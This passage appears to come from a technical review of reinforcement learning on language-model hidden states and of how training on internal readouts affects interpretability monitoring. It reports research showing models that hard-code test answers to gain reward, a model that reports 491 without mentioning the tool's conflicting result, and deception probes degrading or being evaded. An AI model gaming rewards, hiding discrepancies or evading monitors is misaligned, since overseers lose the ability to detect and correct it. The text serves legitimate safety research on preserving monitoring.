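Both estimates have the same average, but the sum over moves gains a random term at every step, while the second expression has only one, however long the episode lasts. If r is either +1 or −1 and each move's term has variance 1, a hundred moves give a variance of about 100, compared with about 1 for the code. The sum over moves would then need a hundred times as many episodes to be equally precise.

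The advantage depends on compact codes that each produce useful behavior over many steps. The noise in r × ε grows with the number of dimensions in the code, and a policy that chose a new code at every step would have as many decisions to credit as an ordinary policy. Kobayashi and colleagues tested such a policy, which started with a high success rate but failed to improve. This fits the argument about credit, but the policy also learned its codes without switching, so the codes may have been worse.

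### Steering the answers that the model learns from

Activation-space exploration (ASE) changes hidden states only while a language model writes its training answers. In *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026) wanted each group of answers to include different approaches. For each question, the model writes two answers without steering and two with each of three steering vectors. ASE adds the vector to the residual stream after the 22nd layer, at every position.

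Zeng and colleagues compute the vectors from pairs of the model's own answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect. They average each answer's hidden states and subtract the incorrect average from the correct one. They then group these differences into three clusters and use each cluster's mean direction as a vector, updating it as training continues.

GRPO then trains the unsteered model on all eight answers. Because steering changes the probability of each token, Zeng and colleagues multiply each token's term by the ratio of its probability under the unsteered model to its probability under the steered one, up to a cap. IPA omits this kind of importance weight. The weighting probably works here because a small steering vector changes the output distribution much less than reading that distribution from layer 6 would.

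All the main scores were measured with steering switched off. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ASE raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests to 30.3%, compared with 25.5% for GRPO. The gain on Qwen3-8B-Base was smaller, from 49.0% to 50.8%. A 2-billion-parameter model that also processes images improved from 50.3% to 55.7% on visual mathematics. Adding steering to the GRPO-trained 1.7B model at test time raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, so most of the benefit comes from training on different answers.

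The direction of the vectors matters less than their design would suggest.

| Vectors used in training Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Average mathematics accuracy (%) | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 25.47 | |
| One random vector at a time | 26.65 | +1.18 |
| Correct and incorrect labels shuffled | 27.56 | +2.09 |
| Three random vectors | 27.76 | +2.29 |
| Learned vectors, reversed | 27.87 | +2.40 |
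| Learned vectors | 30.34 | +4.87 |

Steering away from the correct answers helped about as much as steering at random. Both produced nearly half of the full gain, so much of the benefit seems to come from variety. The learned directions still add about 2.5 points, and Zeng and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the contrast between right and wrong answers is useful.

### Refining the last hidden state

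Hsu and Yao (2026), in *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, trained a policy that adjusts the hidden state before the model produces an answer. Their method, ReLAR, compresses the last layer's hidden states into a summary of 256 numbers. One controller uses this summary to choose how many refinement steps to take, up to three, and another uses it to choose the direction and size of each step. Each step updates the summary. After the last step, the model decodes a mixture of the original hidden state and a vector computed from the summary.

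The reward for a step is the increase in the log-probability of the known correct answer, minus 0.02 for the extra computation. If a step raises that log-probability from −2.0 to −1.5, its reward is 0.48. Training needs no sampled answers and no program to check them. At the same time, a supervised loss trains the model on the correct answer, with a much lower learning rate for the original weights than for the new modules.

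Hsu and Yao compare ReLAR with several larger models that were not fine-tuned on the tasks. Among these tasks, PubMedQA has biomedical questions, GSM8K and GSM-Hard have arithmetic word problems, and HotpotQA has questions that require several documents. The comparison with the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, fine-tuned without refinement, is fairer.

| Accuracy (%) | PubMedQA | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | HotpotQA |
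|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 58.10 | 48.52 | 29.14 | 34.82 |
| Fixed number of steps, no learned direction | 73.01 | 63.84 | 36.52 | 52.83 |
| ReLAR | 77.67 | 68.45 | 41.06 | 57.50 |

Between 62 and 79% of the gain appears without a learned depth or direction, the two things the reward trains, so reinforcement learning accounts for a minority of the improvement. The fine-tuned baseline also looks weak, because Gemma reached 73.47% on PubMedQA with just five examples in the prompt. Hsu and Yao describe their scores as averages over three random seeds but elsewhere give a single fixed seed, so it is unclear how much the results vary.

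### Reading the expected reward

POISE (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*) uses hidden states to improve the advantage estimate but still optimizes the output policy. It trains a linear probe to predict how often the model will solve a question. The probe's inputs are averaged hidden states from the end of the question and the end of the reasoning, plus the entropy of the output. Its prediction replaces the group average in GRPO, so the model needs two answers per question instead of eight and can train on four times as many questions for the same number of answers.

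The probe predicts the success rate for one answer from the hidden states of the other. Suppose a question has a 5% success rate and the model solves it. The advantage should be 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. If the probe used the hidden states of the successful answer, it might detect the success and predict 0.9, which would cut the advantage to 0.1. In a test on mathematics, a version that used each answer's own hidden states scored 40.7%, compared with 50.1% for the full method. PPO, which uses a second network, scored 49.3%.

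Across 17 benchmarks in mathematics, code, science and other areas, POISE averaged 58.1% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 56.8% for DAPO. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, POISE averaged 49.9% and DAPO 48.0%. DAPO was slightly better on both mathematics tests with Qwen3-4B, so POISE's gain on that model came from the other areas.

POISE also gets a signal from questions on which every answer is wrong. If the predicted success rate is 5%, two wrong answers each get an advantage of −0.05, whereas GRPO would give them zero. The signal is weak because it makes these wrong answers less likely without indicating a right one.

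### How these methods compare with IPA

| Method | What counts as the action | Where the reward enters | Weights that change | Is the hidden state trained to match the vocabulary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA | A token sampled from the output policy | The token's probability under π^l | Layers up to l, embedding and unembedding | Yes, at layer l |
| Internal RL | A code that controls the hidden state for many steps | The code's probability | A new policy network | No |
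| ASE | A token sampled from the steered or unsteered model | The token's probability under the unsteered output policy | The language model | No |
| ReLAR | The number, direction and size of refinement steps | The probability of these choices | New modules, and the language model at a lower rate | Yes, but only at the last layer |
| POISE | A token sampled from the output policy | The token's probability under the output policy, with a baseline from the probe | The language model and the probe | No |

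The success of internal RL does not support IPA, because internal RL benefits from making fewer decisions, while IPA still assigns credit to every token, as GRPO does. Internal RL also keeps the sequence model fixed, so the later layers keep the weights they learned together. The internal RL experiments do weaken one argument for IPA, because behaviour was best controlled from the middle of the network, where the hidden states did not have to resemble the output. But the models were very small and were not language models.

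ASE is more relevant because it applies GRPO to Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. It suggests another explanation for BuPO's gains. If random changes to the hidden states can make GRPO more effective by varying the answers, the IPA phase might help in the same way, regardless of what the early layer learns. The comparison is imperfect because ASE steers answers to the same question in different directions, while IPA changes the model once for all of them. Researchers could test this explanation by replacing the IPA phase with random changes of the same size to the same weights, followed by ordinary GRPO.

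ReLAR provides little evidence for or against IPA, because it changes the last layer, which the model already decodes through the vocabulary, and its reward requires the correct answer in advance.

In POISE, the probe only reads the hidden states, and the gradient does not pass through it, though it could if the probe supplied the reward. POISE therefore provides no evidence that training an early layer's predictions would help. It is mainly relevant to how researchers interpret probes after IPA. Choi and colleagues found that the probe worked well across a broad range of layers in Qwen3-4B, without special training to put that information there. A probe at layer 6 that could predict success after IPA would therefore be evidence of a change only if it predicted success less well before IPA.

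## What training on internal readouts does to monitoring

Researchers read a model's hidden states partly to find things that its text does not show, such as whether it has recognised a test or represents its own answer as wrong. IPA trains the model on one of these readings, which could make that reading a less reliable check even if the model's answers improve.

### The objection to training on internals

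The main objection to training on internal readouts predates BuPO. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts makes some thoughts more aligned and others harder to detect. He concluded: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice the Most Forbidden Technique and argued that developers should train only on a model's final output. Developers need interpretability tools to find out when a model misbehaves, and he argues that training on those tools quickly makes them useless for this.

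Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are deceptive and a detector catches 15 of those 20. If training removes 90% of the deceptive answers that the detector catches and none of the others, 6.5 per 100 remain. Deception has fallen by about two thirds, but the detector now catches only 23% of it instead of 75%. A developer who measured progress with the same detector would see a 90% fall.

Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) accepts this argument for language models, unless interpretability tools become so robust that no problematic thought can escape them, which he considers unlikely. He defends a different arrangement modelled on the human brain. He infers that the brain's reward system responds to activity inside the brain's model of the world, because people react to the belief that a friend is suffering even when the friend is far away.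 In his account, this reward changes what a person wants, while a separate learning process changes what the person believes, so the reward does not directly alter the beliefs that trigger it. He later added the correction that the reward will still reinforce a deceptive plan that avoids detection if such a plan already exists by chance.

Byrnes's exception doesn't cover IPA, which updates the same layers it reads. But his original objection doesn't fit IPA well either, because π^l is not a detector of bad behaviour, and the reward comes from a program that marks the final answer. In a reply below his post, Byrnes agrees that there is no sharp line between an interpretability tool attached to a model and an extra output. The reading that IPA trains as an output is one that researchers also use as an interpretability tool.

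### Direct and indirect pressure

Training can affect a probe in two ways, depending on where the probe's score enters the calculation. Suppose a probe gives each answer a score p between 0 and 1 for deception, and the reward is the mark for correctness minus λp, where λ sets the size of the penalty. A policy gradient method then updates the weights in proportion to

(mark − λp) × ∇ log π_θ(answer)

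*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) points out that p is only a number in this setup, because the gradient passes through the probability of the text and never through the probe. Training makes answers with low scores more likely, but the pressure on the hidden states is indirect, since no term directly teaches the model to produce the same answer with different hidden states.

A developer could instead add λp to the training loss and differentiate it. For a linear probe, p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w and b are the probe's weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The derivative of the penalty is

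∂(λp)/∂h = λ p(1 − p) w

Training now puts direct pressure on the hidden state to move against the direction w. If w·h + b falls from 2 to −2, the score drops from 0.88 to 0.12, and this can happen without any change in the text the model writes.

The argument by Taufeeque and colleagues depends on the usual algorithms treating the reward as fixed. When the probe reads the model being trained, a change to the weights also changes p for the same text, so the full derivative of the expected reward has a second term, −λ∇p. The usual algorithms leave this term out.

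Indirect pressure can still harm monitoring. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) cites experiments in which language models learned to evade simple probes, but not more robust ones, during reinforcement learning. Taufeeque and colleagues found that larger penalties on the probe's score and on the KL divergence from the original model made honest solutions more likely in all four models they studied. With large enough penalties, the honest models passed as many tests as models that had no incentive to cheat. BuPO has no KL penalty in either phase, so it lacks one of these safeguards.

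### How IPA changes what a reading means

IPA sends a gradient through the vocabulary reading of layer l, so it directly pressures that reading, but for a different purpose than a deception penalty does.

| Training | Does the gradient pass through the reading? | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | No reading involved | Correct answers |
| GRPO with a probe score in the reward | No | Correct answers with low probe scores |
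| Probe penalty in the loss | Yes | Hidden states with low probe scores |
| IPA | Yes | Hidden states that give high probability to the tokens of correct answers |

The IPA objective does not reward a model for hiding its reasoning from the reading at layer 6. The reading could still become less informative, for at least two reasons.

An auditor often looks for a concept that the model uses but doesn't write. In Gurnee and colleagues' example, the model had to use the concept "Mars" to reach the answer "red". Suppose a layer's reading gives "Mars" a probability of 0.30 and "red" 0.10, and the model writes "red" in a correct answer with an advantage of 1. IPA then raises the score of "red" by 0.90 times the step size and lowers the score of "Mars" by 0.30 times the step size. Over many such updates, the reading would shift from the intermediate step to the next word of the text, which the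 auditor can already see. The concept might survive in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't read, but the auditor would no longer find it with the lens.

The reading may also stop describing what later layers use. For example, tokens A and B might have equal scores at layer 6, with the later layers making B slightly more likely at the output. IPA might then raise A's score at layer 6 by 3 because A is common in correct solutions to other problems. If the later layers cancel that change, the output stays the same, but the reading now gives A a probability of 95%. Anyone relying on the reading would confidently predict A, even though the model is still slightly more likely to write B. A clear reading after IPA may therefore be only a product of the training.

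How much an auditor would lose depends on the layer. If the early layers of Qwen3-4B are as unreadable as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an auditor would lose little at layer 6. IPA might make that layer a fair predictor of ordinary text, as LayerSkip did for the middle layers of Llama models. That would help with predicting early what the model will write, but much less with finding what it leaves out.

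### Drift under ordinary reinforcement learning

Monitoring tools can also fail when they aren't used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models to write short Python functions, with a reward that didn't include a probe. The models could see the test case that would be used to score their answers. Because of a length penalty, hard-coding the expected result earned more reward than solving the problem.

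Deception probes were measured by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. General deception probes, trained on other kinds of text, fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on examples from the coding task reached 1.00. The information was therefore still present in a simple form, but no longer along the direction that had marked deception in general. This change is called representation drift, and adding a probe penalty to the reward did not increase it.

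Retraining probes after reinforcement learning isn't enough by itself, since some of the general probes that failed were trained after it. The fresh probe succeeded because it was trained on labelled examples from the task. Its perfect score is less reassuring than it looks, because a developer who doesn't yet know that a model has begun to hard-code answers won't have such examples.

The general probes may also have been right in a sense, since a probe for dishonesty should give hard-coding a low score if the model no longer represents it as dishonest. After training, the share of responses that endorsed hard-coding as acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. Even if the probes were right in this sense, they failed as monitors because they did not flag the behaviour.

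These results matter for BuPO because most of its training is ordinary GRPO. A probe that stopped working after a BuPO run might have stopped working without IPA, so we would learn little about IPA by comparing the final model only with the untrained one. The size of the drift may also differ in BuPO's setting, because its training problems are in mathematics and don't reward hard-coding.

### Probes as rewards

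The most developed use of probes in training comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false factual claims. One probe finds claims in the model's answer and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores form the main part of the reward. The researchers had trained all four probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that checked claims using web search.

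The design protects the reward from drift. A frozen copy of the original model processes the trained model's text, and the reward probes use that copy's hidden states to compute the score. Changes to the trained model's hidden states can therefore affect the score only by changing what it writes, so the extra derivative term −λ∇p is zero. The researchers also multiplied the probe's score by two ratings from the original model, for legibility and for staying on topic, so that odd text would receive a low reward.

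IPA is meant to change the hidden state it reads, so it cannot use this safeguard. A gradient through a frozen copy would not update any weights.

The combined system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 came from retracting or correcting the flagged claims themselves. To reach 58%, the system also had to generate 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and use the probes to choose among them. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original model achieved a reduction comparable to the trained model's 31% without inserted corrections. Much of the benefit therefore comes from running probes while the model writes.

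Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose among candidate corrections, first from the frozen copy's hidden states and then from the trained model's own. The share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same. This is good evidence that the probes still ranked candidates correctly after training, though it comes from a single training run. The monitoring probes, which training did not target, had a precision of 0.85 to 0.88 on the trained model and detected 56 to 61% of the false claims. The paper gives no figures for the untrained model under the same conditions, so we can't tell from these numbers whether monitoring got worse.

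Retracting a doubtful claim is also easy to learn, which may be why the model learned to do that rather than mislead the probes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this could change with more training. Goodfire's approach was already controversial in early 2026. One commenter on *Goodfire and training on interpretability* argued that some ways of connecting interpretability to a reward make the problem worse, but that a good theory might identify others that don't. The results for *Features as Rewards* are consistent with that view, but they cover only one behaviour in one model.

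### Training against a toxicity probe

Wehner and Fritz tried both kinds of pressure on one model, Gemma-3-1B. They trained linear probes at layer 20 to recognise toxic responses, then used the probes to make the model less toxic.

The experiment applied indirect pressure through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the probe chose the least and most toxic as the pair. For comparison, an ordinary text classifier chose the pairs instead. The experiment applied direct pressure by fine-tuning the model on toxic comments with the probe's score added to the loss and the gradient passing through the frozen probe. The tests after training covered probes held out of training and new probes trained afterwards.

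| Training | Toxic responses | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic text, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic text, probe penalty | 35% | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |

The untrained model gave toxic responses 22 to 23% of the time. With DPO, training on probe scores preserved the probes better than training on a text classifier, the opposite of what one would expect from warnings about the Most Forbidden Technique. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to keep representing toxicity to tell preferred responses from rejected ones.

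That explanation may be unnecessary, because the results are noisy and come from one random seed. If the AUC was computed on the same 100 test responses as the toxicity rate, only about 11 of the classifier-trained model's responses were toxic, and the standard error of its AUC would be about 0.07, as large as the gap between 0.866 and 0.938. The new probes' low score of 0.770 is also odd, since a new probe should normally do at least as well as an old one. Having few toxic examples to learn from could explain it.

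The fine-tuning experiment is closer to IPA because its gradient passes through a linear readout of one layer. The AUC of the probes used in training fell from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958, but new probes did as well as before, so the information was still readable. The penalty barely changed the model's behaviour, which makes this a weak test of stronger training pressure. IPA's pressure is stronger in at least one respect, because nothing else in its objective restrains the hidden states, whereas Wehner and Fritz kept the ordinary language modelling loss.

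### Which tools IPA could affect

The logit lens is the most exposed, because it differs from π^l only in the normalisation. IPA also changes the unembedding matrix, so logit-lens readings can shift at every layer, even if the hidden states stay the same. This matters to auditors who use the lens. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to know something that they would not openly state, such as the user's gender, and then had another language model try to uncover it. Tools based on the logit lens and on sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a combination of learned features, consistently raised the auditor's success rate, but they were less effective than the best text-only methods.

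Probes do not depend on the unembedding matrix, but IPA can still move the hidden states away from those the probes were trained on. This can happen at any depth, including above the trained layer.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA starts as two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to describe a hidden state in a few short paragraphs, and the second learns to rebuild the hidden state from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The trained NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the hidden states of three Claude models.

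In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and a separate method supported this. IPA could disturb this kind of evidence, because it trains hidden states to predict the next token instead of a result that the model will need later.

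NLA descriptions also often contain made-up details about the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on themes that recur across several tokens. Each description takes about 500 tokens to generate, which makes it impractical to generate one for every token of a long answer.

IPA would affect an NLA less directly than it would affect the logit lens. The Claude NLAs in the main tests read a layer two thirds of the way through the model, which would be layer 24 in Qwen3-4B. They also rescale every hidden state to length 1, so a change in length alone would not affect them, though it would affect π^l. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs transferred well between differently fine-tuned versions of a model, but did not study this carefully. None of those versions is known to have been trained with anything like IPA.

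What an NLA finds can depend on which layer it reads. In an audit of a model with a hidden goal, an NLA that read a layer just before the midpoint revealed the goal, while NLAs that read layers two thirds of the way through the model showed only some of the resulting habits. If IPA moves information to earlier layers, as Tan and colleagues believe, the best layer to audit could change too.

### A test of monitoring before and after IPA

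Tan and colleagues do not report how well any monitoring tool worked before and after IPA. Testing this would take much less compute than the training itself, because most of the test only requires running existing models on fixed text.

The comparison needs five versions of Qwen3-4B: the original, one after 30 rounds of IPA, one after 30 rounds of ordinary GRPO, and the final models from full BuPO and full GRPO runs. Comparing the two 30-round models would show the immediate effect of IPA, and comparing the two final models would show whether any difference lasts through the GRPO phase. Without the GRPO models, ordinary drift could look like an effect of IPA.

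All five should read the same solutions, so that differences in the text don't affect the readings. The labels should describe things that the next token doesn't reveal:

- an intermediate result that the solution uses but never states
- whether the solution already contains an error
- whether the model's answer contradicts the output of a tool, as in the case of 491 and 492

The last of these depends on the model's own behaviour, so the researchers would first need to collect examples from each version.

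They should choose the tools and layers before training begins. IPA trains layer 6 and also changes the weights of layer 3, while layers 12, 18, 24 and 30 change only through their input. They would need a logit lens and probes at each of these layers and, if they have enough compute, an NLA at layer 24. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors to train an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model after its initial fine-tuning. They should apply the logit lens to each hidden state with both the old and the new unembedding matrix, which would separate changes in the matrix from changes in the states.

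Each probe needs three versions: the original, one retrained on general data, and one retrained on labelled examples from the task. The separate versions matter because a probe retrained on general data can fail where one retrained on the task succeeds, as the coding experiments show. Of those two, a developer who doesn't know what to look for can train only the one that uses general data.

Accuracy is not enough, because a probe can read information that the model may not use. A tutorial from Bau Lab recommends checking probes with causal interventions. Researchers could remove the direction that a tool associates with an intermediate result, as Gurnee and colleagues did, and measure how much the output changes. They should compare this change with the effect of removing a random direction of the same size.

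| Original tool after IPA | Tool retrained on the task | Effect of removing its direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Same as before | The tool is still valid |
| Fails | Works | Same as before | The model encodes the information differently |
| Fails | Fails | Cannot be tested | The information is gone or a simple tool can't read it |
| Works | Works | Much smaller | Later layers no longer use what the tool reads |

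The last row describes the most dangerous outcome because the tool would pass every accuracy test. IPA's objective also makes this outcome the most plausible at layer 6, since training rewards a clear reading there whether or not later layers use it.

With 200 positive and 200 negative examples, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.016, so a drop of 0.05 would be detectable. Each type of training should have at least three runs, because drift may vary from run to run.

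Tools at other layers help only if they don't fail for the same reason as the one at layer 6. In the coding experiments, a range of general deception probes declined together. If the readings at layers 12 to 30 fall along with the one at layer 6, holding them out of training has not kept them independent, and developers would need a different kind of evidence, such as behavioural tests. If only layer 6 changes, auditors could read another layer.

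A developer who uses IPA can keep a copy of the model from before the first phase. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes requiring companies that train on interpretability tools to run their evaluations on the older version. Those evaluations would miss any bad behaviour the model learns later, including during the GRPO phase. It would be better to test the new model's behaviour directly and also have the old model read its answers, as in *Features as Rewards*, so that the original probes keep working on familiar hidden states. These checks can catch problems that show in the text, but not those the new model represents internally and never writes down.
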